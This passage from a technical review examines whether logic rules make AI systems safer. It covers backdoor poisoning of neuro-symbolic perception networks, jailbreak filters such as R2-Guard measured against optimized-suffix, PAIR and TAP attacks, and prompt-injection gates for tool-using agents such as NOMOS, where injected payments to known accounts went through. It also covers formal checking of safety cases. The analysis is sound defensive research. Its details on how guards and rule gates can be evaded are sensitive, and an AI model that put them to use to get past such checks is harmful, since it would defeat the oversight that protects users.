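The reachability limit assumes that the trigger produces the same concept every time, but in practice it often didn't. With the target 24, the poisoned model succeeded on 14% of inputs with a trusted 3, 33% with a trusted 4, 37% with a trusted 6 and 14% with a trusted 8. The trigger therefore produced an 8 in some cases and a 6, a 4 or a 3 in others. This didn't help the attacker. The overall success rate stayed at about one in ten, because each reading reaches the target with only one trusted digit and the network has no access to that digit.

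An attacker who can see the trusted digit would be in a better position. Such an attacker could plant several triggers, each for a different forged digit, and show the one that fits. An attacker who also controls the second digit needs no luck at all. The table gives the share of cases in which the program would allow the target, assuming that every trigger works and all digits are equally common:

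| Target | One fixed forged digit | Forged digit chosen to fit the trusted one | Both digits forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Sum 9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum 13 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Product 24 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Product 13 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The low success rates against DeepProbLog thus depend mostly on the trusted digit and much less on the arithmetic. Attacks fail in every column only when the target answer is impossible, such as a product of 13. Corallo and colleagues excluded attacks on the context because the task would then reduce to an ordinary backdoor in the perception network. They leave tasks with several images for later work and suggest adding trusted context to tasks that have none. For example, a driving system might check the camera against a map of every traffic light, as long as the attacker can't change the map.

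They also leave open the case of a stronger attacker who can poison the concept labels as well as the final answers. Their models learned only from final answers, so there were no concept labels to poison. Many real systems use concept labels, partly to prevent reasoning shortcuts. An attacker could label a stop sign carrying the trigger as a round sign with the number 80, and give it the matching answer. The poisoned example would be consistent with the rules, and the network would learn the forged concepts directly instead of inferring them.

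### Attacks on the rules themselves

All these experiments assume that the logic program is intact. In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), Manoj Parmar argues that neuro-symbolic systems are not inherently safe and that attackers can target every layer. According to a summary by Corallo and colleagues, these layers include the perception network, the symbolic knowledge, the reasoning, the data and the orchestration (the software that coordinates the components). Parmar describes possible attacks but doesn't measure how often they succeed.

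The driving task shows why the symbolic knowledge would be an attractive target. An attacker who removed the rules that connect obstacles with stopping would need no trigger or poisoned images, because the car would drive on even if the perception network detected every pedestrian correctly. The orchestration is also a target because it delivers the trusted context. If an attacker can replace the trusted digit on its way to the program, the digit can no longer be trusted, and the last column of the table applies.

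*Security of AI-Systems* (Müller, Vogt and colleagues, 2022), a study published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, had already dealt specifically with symbolic and hybrid AI. The security of these systems is a practical concern in cybersecurity, where they face attackers by design. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey of 103 publications, presents combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning as a remedy for brittleness against novel attacks. But if an intruder can edit an intrusion detector's rules, a known attack may be enough to evade it.

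In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model looks up documents before it answers. Attackers can plant false documents in the collection, much as they can poison training data. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) classifies this as a risk to the collection's integrity, traces it to the software weakness CWE-345 (insufficient checking that data is authentic), and links it to 11 countermeasures. A neuro-symbolic system would have the same weakness if it loaded facts from a shared knowledge graph without checking who wrote them.

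Tampering with rules is at least easier to catch than tampering with weights. A team can review a short program line by line, sign the approved version and have the system reject any other version. This works for the few dozen rules of a traffic sign recognizer. A knowledge graph that holds millions of facts and changes every day is too large to review by hand, and a single false entry could go unnoticed for as long as a poisoned image.

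## Do logical rules protect language models against adversarial prompts?

In a jailbreak, an attacker words a forbidden request so that a language model's safeguards don't detect it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Developers have tried to defend against both with the same design as the road sign pipeline. A neural component assigns probabilities to safety categories or extracts facts from the text, and a rule layer then allows or blocks the output or action.

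### Linking safety categories

Many chatbots have a filter that estimates how likely a request is to be unsafe. Purely neural filters score categories such as "self-harm" and "self-harm instructions" separately, although the second implies the first. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) connected such categories with weighted rules. For the final version, Kang and Li (2025) took 35 category scores from four existing filters and wrote 52 rules, of which 35 direct rules state that a request in a given category is unsafe and 17 indirect rules link one category to another.

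The rule layer can be a Markov logic network, like the one Yang and colleagues used for road signs. Evidence for one category then raises the probability of another, as the word STOP raised the probability of a stop sign.

Suppose every rule has a weight of 2, as in that example, and the filters give a request probabilities of 0.8 for "self-harm instructions", 0.3 for "self-harm" and 0.4 for "unsafe". The direct rule "self-harm is unsafe" raises "unsafe" to 0.47, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets the request through. Adding the rule "self-harm instructions are self-harm" first raises "self-harm" from 0.30 to 0.58. The direct rule then raises "unsafe" to 0.57, and the filter blocks the request.

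An exact calculation covers every combination of categories, and each new category doubles the number of combinations. Kang and Li's second method, a probabilistic circuit, sorts related categories into groups and applies the rules to one group at a time. Twenty categories have about a million combinations, but four groups of five have 128 in total. The circuit took 6 milliseconds per request, compared with 112 for the exact calculation, and was equally accurate. Both times are short compared with the time the neural filters take. LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, took 1.34 seconds by itself, and R2-Guard with the circuit took 1.35 seconds.

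The first column of results below covers six collections of safe and unsafe prompts. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a filter ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. The other columns give the share of harmful requests that each filter flagged at a threshold of 0.5:

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Harmful, no attack | Optimized suffix | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
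|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 0.772 | 82.4% | 61.2% | 73.8% | 49.1% | 10.1% |
| Aegis (permissive) | 0.831 | 89.5% | 85.7% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 29.8% |
| Highest score from several filters | 0.833 | 88.3% | 65.6% | 80.2% | 55.7% | 27.8% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.835 | 93.2% | 84.4% | 80.2% | 84.8% | 20.2% |
| R2-Guard (circuit) | 0.882 | 100% | 97.3% | 94.5% | 58.3% | 36.9% |

An optimized suffix is a string that an algorithm appends to the request. AutoDAN evolves prompts by trial and selection, while PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite them.

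On ordinary prompts, the third row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same neural filters as R2-Guard and takes their highest score. Rules raised the result from 0.833 to 0.882. Direct rules alone raised it only to 0.841, so most of the gain depends on the links between categories. This comparison isolates the effect of the rules better than most of the image experiments did, although a trained layer without rules might also combine the scores better than a maximum does.

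R2-Guard did best against three of the four attacks, but PAIR reduced its detection rate to 58.3%, well below the rates for Aegis and Logic Tensor Networks. Kang and Li suggest that PAIR and TAP sometimes make the request itself less harmful. That may be true, but two other filters still flagged more than 80% of the requests under PAIR.

Every request in the attack tests was harmful, so these tests could not measure false alarms. False alarms are a concern because a direct rule holds in every world where the request is unsafe, and so can only raise the probability of "unsafe". For example, if a harmless request scored 0.2 for "unsafe" and 0.05 for each of the 35 categories, the direct rules alone, at R2-Guard's average learned weight of 5.57, would raise 0.2 to about 0.6, enough to block it. The indirect rules would change that figure, and real scores may be lower. Measuring how often harmless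 requests are blocked would require testing them at the same threshold. The scores for ordinary prompts don't provide this measurement because they measure ranking, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

The attacks were also not fully adaptive. Kang and Li optimized suffixes against other models and against a small network trained to imitate R2-Guard. The suffixes optimized against the imitation lowered LlamaGuard's detection rate by 21 points and R2-Guard's by less than 3, so the imitation may have been a poor stand-in. Kang and Li attribute the robustness to the rules, because an attacker must keep all the category scores consistent with them. But a text that appears to belong to no category breaks none of the 52 rules. Each indirect rule also links two scores from the same filter, so fooling that filter can lower both. The rules therefore provide much weaker redundancy than a road sign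 system gets from detectors that fail independently.

Neural filters have also improved since then. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a filter to reason before it answers, and they report an average F1 score 20.84% higher than LlamaGuard 3's. According to *LPG* (2026), some newer filters read a written policy with each request, so they don't need retraining when the policy changes. R2-Guard's lead over the first LlamaGuard is therefore weak evidence about whether rules would improve a current filter.

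### Checking what an agent does

A language-model agent uses tools, such as programs that transfer money or change bookings. A rule layer can check the agent's calls to these tools instead of its prose. This is easier because a call to transfer money, for example, already has separate fields for the recipient and the amount.

Researchers apply the rules at different stages. *Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's whole plan before it starts, including whether every possible sequence of steps obeys the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks actions against rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to translate instructions into Cedar, a language for access policies, and an analyzer to check the result. They report covering much more of the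 written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. Other systems use a solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. *VERAFI* (2025) cites Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks as a commercial use of policies translated into a solver's language.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. The three work at a company, Corners, and tested their own system. A language model translates each sentence of a written policy into candidate rules, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that most attempts produce. An ordinary program checks that the rules can work. A gate then compares every proposed tool call with the rules, without using a language model. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so if an injected instruction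 leads the agent to claim that the user approved a payment, the gate ignores the claim.

The check on the rules proved necessary. The model turned a retail policy's instruction to "authenticate the user first" into a rule that also blocked the authentication tools, so no conversation could start. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for the retailer. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules did not work.

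These checks examine a rule's form, not its meaning. One telecom policy required the agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the translated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. An airline rule against modifying basic economy flights also blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. A person had made the same mistake in the reference rules, so comparing the translated rules with them could not reveal it.

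To test NOMOS against prompt injection, Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with attackers' goals. The attack success rate is the share of these combinations in which the benchmark's scorer counts the attacker's goal as achieved. The table gives the results for banking, with the same agent model throughout:

| Defense | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
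|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Removing tools the task seems not to need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent also checks calls with fixed logic, but in this version a language model writes new rules for each task. Most of its failures came from tasks where the user asked to pay a bill but didn't name the account. Rules based on such a request cannot identify the right account. NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user named or has paid before, however the user words the request.

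With no attacker present, NOMOS refused three calls in 48 banking runs. Two were legitimate payments to an account that appeared only in the bill, and the third was a refund the agent had misdirected. The 8.3-point difference in completed tasks could be due to chance, because the runs covered only 16 different tasks.

The gate adds almost no delay. A decision takes about 3 microseconds, and an airline conversation took 21.3 seconds on average with the gate and 20.1 without it. Yu and colleagues also rebuilt *PolicyGuard* (2026), in which a second language model reads the whole conversation before every call that would change something. Conversations with this check took 37.1 seconds, with no significant difference in task success. Running a solver at every call would also add time, but Yu and colleagues don't report how much.

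### A valid decision about false facts

A rule layer can guarantee that an action satisfies the policy given the facts the layer receives, but it cannot guarantee that those facts are true. Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if a manager has approved it. If hostile text makes the neural component report a false approval in 5 of 100 cases, a solver that applies the rule perfectly will still allow all 5 payments.

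Logical rules can enforce a policy without ensuring that the facts they are applied to are true. *LEANGUARD* (2026) includes a proof in Lean that its procedure admits only calls the formal policy permits, assuming the inputs can be trusted. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) explicitly excludes a compromised source of facts from its guarantees. *From ambiguous utterances to governed reuse classes* (2026) gives an example in which the policy may permit a system to say that a customer has "documented hardship" even though this is false.

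Some of the facts a rule depends on are easier to establish than others. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* uses a rule against sending a message outside the organization if the message contains sensitive data and was influenced by untrusted input. The tool call shows where the message is going, and software can record which inputs the agent had read. But deciding whether a paragraph is sensitive may require a language model, which an attacker can try to fool. *ShieldAgent* (2025) depends more heavily on such judgments because it extracts facts from the agent's output before generating code to check the rules.

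NOMOS largely avoids the problem by distrusting what the agent reads. The price is that it also rejects true information, such as the correct account number in a genuine bill. The cost depends on how often a legitimate task involves a person, address or file that the user didn't name:

| AgentDojo tasks | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, NOMOS | Completed without attack, no gate | Completed without attack, NOMOS |
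|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messages | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

On Slack, the gate stopped every attack but left the agent nearly useless. An earlier set of Slack rules let 14.3% of attacks through and completed 57.1% of the ordinary tasks. One of those earlier rules checked for a field that the tools didn't have, so it never took effect.

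The gate sometimes got even simple facts wrong. To decide whether a user had requested a change, it looked for words such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages, without checking which change the user meant. In one travel test, the user had asked for an email, but the gate let the agent create the attacker's calendar event. In other tests, it treated the numbers in a user's list as file names and let the agent delete those files. With a second agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, the gate also let the agent delete 37 emails on the attacker's orders across eight office tests. The scorer did not count these deletions as successful attacks because the attacker's final goal had failed.

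The banking results have a similar gap. In 11 of 140 tests, Llama-3.3-70B sent injected payments, totalling $41,250, to accounts the user had paid before. The policy permits such payments, and the official attack success rate was still zero. An attacker whose account is already in the payment history would therefore pass the recipient rule. The rules block only the outcomes they exclude, which is the same weakness that reachability measures in a poisoned image recognizer.

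Yu and colleagues also ran an attack they call adaptive, and its success rate against NOMOS was again zero. But this attack succeeded against the undefended agent in only 34.7% of cases, compared with 46.5% for the standard attack, so it wasn't a particularly strong test. An attacker with full knowledge of the rules would look for a harmful action that they permit, or for a way to corrupt the facts they rely on. The payments to known accounts show that the rules can let harmful actions through even when nobody is deliberately searching for ones they permit.

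Attackers can also target the policy document. *Text2NGAC* (2026) uses several language models to turn written access policies into a formal graph of permissions. When the researchers planted malicious text in the documents, the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time. The resulting permissions passed every structural check because they matched the altered document. The design relies on expert review, or on controls over who can edit the documents, to guard against such attacks.

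Giving the language model less authority can limit the damage from adversarial prompts. In *Sapien* (2026), fixed rules might allow an agent to send one email to a particular colleague, and a language model then checks whether the email faithfully summarizes a document. Hostile text may cause the model to accept a bad summary, but it cannot make the system send the email to anyone else. When a system must extract facts from text, *PAGR* (2026) recommends checking them independently before the rules use them and publishing the error rate of that check.

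## Can a logic program check a safety case?

In the systems described so far, the rules help to identify a road sign or block a payment. Under the evidence claim, they instead check the argument that a system is safe.

People find such arguments hard to check by hand. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) reports that an assurance case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents. Most of the text is ordinary prose. Reviewers first have to extract the argument from the documents, and with very long cases they may end up commenting mainly on the presentation (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). They also usually know less about the system than its developers, who may not explain what seems obvious to them.

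Reviewers also miss faults in safety cases. *Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) describes a study by Greenwell and colleagues in which two people looked for faulty reasoning in real safety cases, and each overlooked faults the other found. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) partly attributes several aviation incidents to defective assurance cases, and cites the review into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

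### A small safety case as a program

The delivery robot's main claim was that it fails to stop for fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. The claim rested on a test of the perception network and a proof about the rule layer. As a logic program, the case looks like this:

```
safe :- misses_few, stops_on_report, not braking_doubt.
misses_few :- image_test_passed, not test_doubt.
stops_on_report :- proof_checked.
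image_test_passed.
proof_checked.
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The first three lines are rules, and the last two are facts, which the program takes as given. To check whether "safe" holds, a solver works backward from it. "Safe" requires "misses_few", which requires the passed image test, a fact. "Safe" also requires "stops_on_report", which follows from the checked proof. Nothing in the program yields either of the two doubts, so the solver derives "safe".

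Now someone notices that the team took all 20,000 test images in daylight, and adds a defeater:

```
test_doubt :- daylight_only, not night_test_passed.
daylight_only.
```

The solver can now derive "test_doubt", so "misses_few" fails, which makes "safe" fail too. If the team tests the network at night and adds the fact "night_test_passed", the solver can no longer derive "test_doubt", and the main claim holds again.

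Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes a conclusion that followed from the old ones. The program above is non-monotonic, because adding a fact removed a conclusion. This suits safety cases, where engineers accept a claim on the evidence they have and withdraw it if someone raises a good objection.

The flexibility comes from the word "not", which here means only that the program cannot derive something. The first version of the program derived that the robot was safe because nobody had entered the problem with the daylight images. Graydon gives the example of a householder who looks into her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is none. Her conclusion is reasonable, but only as reliable as her search. Likewise, a solver can check whether a case has unanswered defeaters on record, but not whether anyone looked for them properly.

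### What s(CASP) checks

In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Murugesan, Wong and colleagues built a tool that does this translation for full-sized cases. DARPA paid for the work under an earlier program on software certification. The cases follow a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which requires authors to record defeaters explicitly and state how each step of the argument is supposed to work.

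An author first breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software, the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is "its intended environment". A plugin for the editor then exports the case as a program. Arguments become rules, evidence becomes facts, and the main claim becomes the question for the solver. Defeaters become constraints that block the claims they attack.

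The solver is s(CASP), which uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming designed for incomplete information and rules with exceptions. It works backward from the question and uses only the relevant rules, so it can print a short explanation of why a claim holds. If the claim fails, the user queries its negation, and the explanation lists the unresolved defeaters.

Murugesan and colleagues defined six checks. Some of them involve "theories", which are reusable pieces of argument that someone has examined in advance:

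| Check | What the solver looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A derivation of the main claim that no defeater blocks | The drone software is fit for purpose |
| Consistency | Statements that a rule declares incompatible | "Has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | All the properties that a claim requires | The software does what is intended, does it correctly and has no unacceptable side effects |
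| Completeness | The same property for every object of one type | Every assessment is finished, including the security assessment |
| Correct use of theories | All the parts that a reused argument calls for | The static analysis argument comes with its required evidence |
| Compatible theories | Reused arguments that a rule forbids together | Testing to one level of avionics rigor alongside code coverage to another |

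Only the first check works on the case alone. For most of the others, someone must first write rules about the subject, such as which properties conflict or what evidence a standard demands. Murugesan and colleagues acknowledge that adequacy rules require a deeper understanding of the field. The effort may be worthwhile for a large case, because the same rules can check every later version.

Their opening example shows how much depends on these rules. A teenager's father has to decide whether Tim, a college student, is a safe driver. The case includes the claim that Tim has had no accidents, but one testimonial mentions a minor accident that the authorities never recorded. The case also omits the condition of Tim's car. A solver can find the contradiction only if someone has entered the accident as a separate statement and written a rule that it conflicts with a clean record. It can detect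 the missing information about the car only if a rule requires it. A careful father would notice both problems without writing any rules, but he might miss them in a 500-page document.

The researchers tried the method on ArduCopter, open-source software for small drones, and on industrial cases from avionics and nuclear power. They report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases. They don't report how many faults the solver found, how many it missed or how often it raised false alarms, so their paper shows that the translation is feasible but not that it improves reviews.

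The translation also has a weakness in how it handles evidence. Unless an author specifies how a statement's properties relate to its objects, the export records the statement as a fact. In the robot's case, the program would treat "image_test_passed" as true just because someone had typed it.

### Trusta and the braking robot

A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had combined formal solvers with language models in a tool called Trusta. It draws an assurance case as a tree of claims and attaches a formula to each. To check whether supporting claims F₁ to Fₙ really establish a parent claim F, it asks a solver whether this formula can be true:

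F₁ and F₂ and … and Fₙ and not F.

If no values satisfy the subclaims while violating the parent claim, the parent claim follows. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample that lets the author see quickly what is wrong. Suppose a system has to respond within 2 seconds, and the subclaims are only that processing takes less than 1 second and sending a message takes less than 1.5 seconds. The solver might return a processing time of 0.9 seconds and a sending time of 1.4 seconds, which add up to 2.3 seconds.

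The main example is a warehouse robot that has to stop before it hits an obstacle. It detects obstacles at 3 metres, drives at up to 1 metre per second, begins to brake within 0.1 seconds and slows down by at least 0.18 metres per second every second. In the worst case, it travels 0.1 metres before braking and 1²/(2 × 0.18) = 2.78 metres while braking, so it stops within 2.88 metres. Without a minimum for the braking, the solver could set it to 0.1, and braking alone would take 5 metres. Chen and colleagues say that building the tree made them notice that the minimum was necessary. They also report that Trusta revealed subtle problems in other industrial cases. They built more than a dozen of these cases but don't say how many problems they found.

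The first of the language models' two tasks was to break a claim down into supporting claims. Chen and colleagues compared the results with 57 fragments of human-made cases from seven fields, including drones, cars and pacemakers. The average similarity in meaning was mostly between 50% and 80%, and 18 of the fragments matched completely. These figures measure resemblance rather than accuracy, since a generated argument may repeat the human one's mistakes or improve on it.

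The second task was to turn sentences into formulas. GPT-3.5 received 20 sentences from the robot's case. It failed on the first five, which contained no explicit constraint, and people had to write those formulas. These five included the claims most directly about safety, such as "the goods on the shelf will not slide" and "able to decelerate to a standstill before impact". Most of the other 15 translations were logically sound, although many needed new variable names before the solver could use them. The successes were mostly sentences like "cargo mass is 1 kg".

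One of the corrections left a formula that no longer matches its sentence exactly. The case states that braking exerts a force of less than 0.5 newtons on the goods. The model translated this correctly as "less than 0.5", but the final formula uses "at most 0.5". The likely reason is that a 1 kg load slowed at the maximum permitted rate experiences a force of exactly 0.5 newtons, so the original claim doesn't follow. The change is harmless, since friction can hold the goods against almost four times that force, but the solver verified a slightly different claim from the one a reviewer reads.

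### Language models as authors and critics

Trusta's models are long out of date, but later studies still found plenty of work for people. In *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025), language models generated assurance cases in a fixed file format from 20 written requirements. Of 950 files, 587 contained errors. Some copied the template, and others had a main claim but no evidence. The success rate was 95% for phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, and 9% for Llama-3.1-70B, which is several times larger. The test therefore seems to measure mostly how well a model follows a format. Newer models probably do better, and a simple program can catch these errors, but a file in the right format can still contain a bad argument.

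Other researchers use language models as critics. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu and colleagues wrote established review criteria as logical predicates, put them into prompts and had four models review cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models detected some real problems, but they also reported problems that didn't exist and wrote comments too general to be useful, so the researchers want people to refine the reviews. The researchers scored each review on how coherent, useful and informative it was. A stricter test would be to plant known faults in a case and count how many the models find.

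A language model can also propose defeaters, which a solver can't do, but it is hard to tell good defeaters from bad ones. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites an earlier study in which two safety experts reviewed generated defeaters and agreed little about their quality. The paper proposes a trained classifier as a more objective judge. But the classifier has to be trained on someone's judgments, and if experts disagree, it is unclear what its accuracy would mean.

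Objections that are easy to answer can make a safety case look better tested than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are presumably objections of this kind. A solver treats every answered defeater alike, so it would not flag a hundred trivial ones. The paper recommends recording why each objection was raised, how serious it is and, above all, why it was dismissed.

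In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) raises the more basic question of whether people produce good cases despite the struggle of writing them or because of it. If the struggle is what makes engineers notice a missing minimum for the brakes, then a tool that writes the case for them removes part of the benefit. Bloomfield still expects automation to spread, and suggests that engineers, who now have to justify using AI for this work, may in future have to justify not using it.

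### How many real defeaters could a solver catch?

Gohar and colleagues collected defeaters from six published safety arguments, including their own work on small drones, and sorted them into seven categories. They list 38 subtypes but don't say how often each occurs, so one can estimate only what share of the subtypes a solver could catch. The last two columns below give such an estimate, which is not part of the taxonomy. One column assumes only a faithful translation of the case, and the other also assumes that someone has written a checklist of required items as rules.

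| Category | Example | Subtypes | Caught from the case alone | Caught with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly" | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| Context of use | Strong wind drains the battery | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Validity of evidence | The training data left out wind near tall buildings | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Requirements | The diagnostics don't cover the communications system | 5 | 1 | 2 |
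| Structure of the system | There is no backup transmitter | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversaries | Someone jams the radio link | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence makes the drone hit an obstacle | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 38 | 4 | 7 |

The four subtypes in the first of these columns are circular arguments, conclusions that don't follow, confusion of necessary with sufficient conditions, and inconsistent requirements. Using a checklist adds three more subtypes, which are omitted evidence, missing requirements and missing backups. The total is 11% of all subtypes without a checklist and 18% with one.

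The review by Greenwell and colleagues gives actual frequencies, though from only three safety cases. According to Graydon, the reviewers found 45 fallacies:

- 16 uses of the wrong reasons for a claim
- 10 cases of ambiguous language
- 5 omissions of key evidence
- 5 red herrings
- 4 hasty generalizations
- 3 wrong conclusions
- 2 assumptions that what is true of the parts is true of the whole

If a solver with a checklist caught all the omissions and wrong conclusions, it would find 8 of the 45, which is again 18%. Even that is optimistic, because an author who wants to draw a wrong conclusion can write a rule that permits it, such as "if someone has reviewed the code and the unit tests pass, the software meets its deadlines". The solver will then apply that rule like any other.

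These shares concern finding defeaters. Once a person or a language model has raised one, a solver can track it, whatever its category, and show which claims fail if there is no backup transmitter or if the wind data are wrong. Graydon mentions a similar proposal by Rushby, that evaluators temporarily remove an assumption and observe how the proof fails. In a case of several hundred pages, a solver may be more useful for tracking defeaters than for finding them, because an objection on page 40 can undermine a claim on page 400.

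### Did anyone show that formal arguments help?

Graydon's main complaint is that researchers promoted formal arguments without evidence that they help. The paper surveys 20 publications that proposed making assurance arguments formal. Six of them claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in a conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence of a benefit or of a problem to solve. Eleven proposed translating the content of arguments into logic, and only one of those tried to show that real arguments contain the kind of error a proof checker finds, by citing the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found.

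Graydon replies that those fallacies were the wrong kind. A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's form, which remains visible if one replaces all the names with meaningless symbols. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. None of the seven kinds the reviewers found is strictly formal. To show what a proof checker can miss, Graydon wrote a short program in Prolog, a logic programming language. Its two facts are that the Desert Bank is a bank and that a bank is next to a river. Its rule is that each member of a category is next to whatever the category is next to. Prolog then derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The form of the argument is valid, but "bank" means a financial institution in the first fact and the edge of a river in the second. A reasoning shortcut causes the same problem in a neuro-symbolic system.

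Formal arguments also have drawbacks. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors need to understand a safety case, and many of them never learned formal logic. If a formal version leads them to make more mistakes than the solver finds, the system ends up less safe. Reviewers also can't save much time by reading only the informal parts. A case might contain the premise that a task takes 250 milliseconds, measured on the false assumption that nothing interrupts it. Whether this matters depends on how the argument uses the number, so reviewers have to read the formal argument too.

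Graydon proposed experiments to settle the matter. One group of volunteers would check an argument for informal fallacies only, and another would check it for both formal and informal fallacies, to measure how much time automation could save and how many formal fallacies people miss. Other volunteers would read formal and informal versions of the same argument, to compare reading speed and understanding. Researchers would also need to measure the effort of translation and the reliability of judgments about evidence.

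The *Assurance 2.0* manifesto accepts part of this criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby keep safety cases in ordinary language but want the steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that a claim must be true if the claims below it are. People judge separately whether the evidence is relevant and strong enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks, treats this style as a middle ground between informal argument and formal proof. Bloomfield and Rushby also demand an active search for defeaters and reject the idea that a single number can express confidence in a case.

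This separation helps because it shows where the doubt lies. Graydon discusses a common argument that the team looked for hazards adequately and dealt with every hazard it found, so it has dealt with all hazards. An accident from an unidentified hazard would refute that conclusion. Changing the first premise to "the team found every hazard" makes the argument deductive, but as Graydon says, it only moves the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby could answer that the move is intentional, because a reviewer now sees a strong premise and can ask what supports it, instead of having to notice a gap between two weaker ones.

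That reply is sensible, but it offers no measurements. The manifesto promised trials in industry and cited Graydon's ideas for evaluating them. Four years later, the s(CASP) paper, which both men co-wrote, reported feedback from users but no comparison with ordinary review. The same evidence is missing for newer tools. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a talk from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Lehman (2025) asked whether there was "any science behind the buzz" about language models in certification.

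### What the solver takes on trust

If the translation is faithful, a solver can establish that the main claim follows from the listed facts and rules. It can also establish that no forbidden combination occurs, that every checklist item is present and that every recorded defeater has an answer. People are bad at checking these things across hundreds of pages. But the solver establishes only consistency and completeness relative to the rules, so it cannot detect that a hazard is missing if no rule covers it.

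The solver can't establish that the evidence is true or that the formulas mean what the sentences mean. It also can't tell whether a rule is justified, which is the easiest of these problems to overlook because a rule looks like logic. Robustness certificates are a good example, since they cover only small changes to particular test images. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, argue that this kind of result does not support a claim that the whole system is robust. Yet an author can write

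```
robust_on_the_road :- certified_on_test_images.
```

and enter the certificates for the driving system of Manginas and colleagues as the fact. The solver would then derive that the car is robust on the road from proofs that cover less than one brightness step per pixel. To reject the rule, a reviewer has to know what the certificates cover and what fog does to a camera image.

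## Can mixed evidence be combined into one estimate of risk?

A logic program can record that a system passed a test, but not how strongly that result supports the system's safety. People deciding whether to deploy the system need at least an estimate of this. Their evidence may include a robustness certificate, a month of simulation and an engineer's opinion about how the system handles wet leaves. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to combine such evidence into one probability.

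### Seven kinds of evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence for AI safety cases into seven families. The table applies them to the delivery robot, with examples made up for the purpose:

| Family | Example | What the result measures | Question about its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 12 misses on 20,000 test images | A frequency on those images | Do the images represent the campus? |
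| Comparative | Fewer misses than the previous version | A difference between two systems | Is the comparison fair? |
| Model-based | A simulation of a million crossings | A frequency in a simulated world | Do the assumptions fit real data? |
| Expert-derived | An engineer's estimate for wet leaves | A degree of belief | Do the experts state their uncertainty? |
| Formal | A proof that every report of a pedestrian triggers a stop | Yes or no, under stated assumptions | Does the verified model match the software? |
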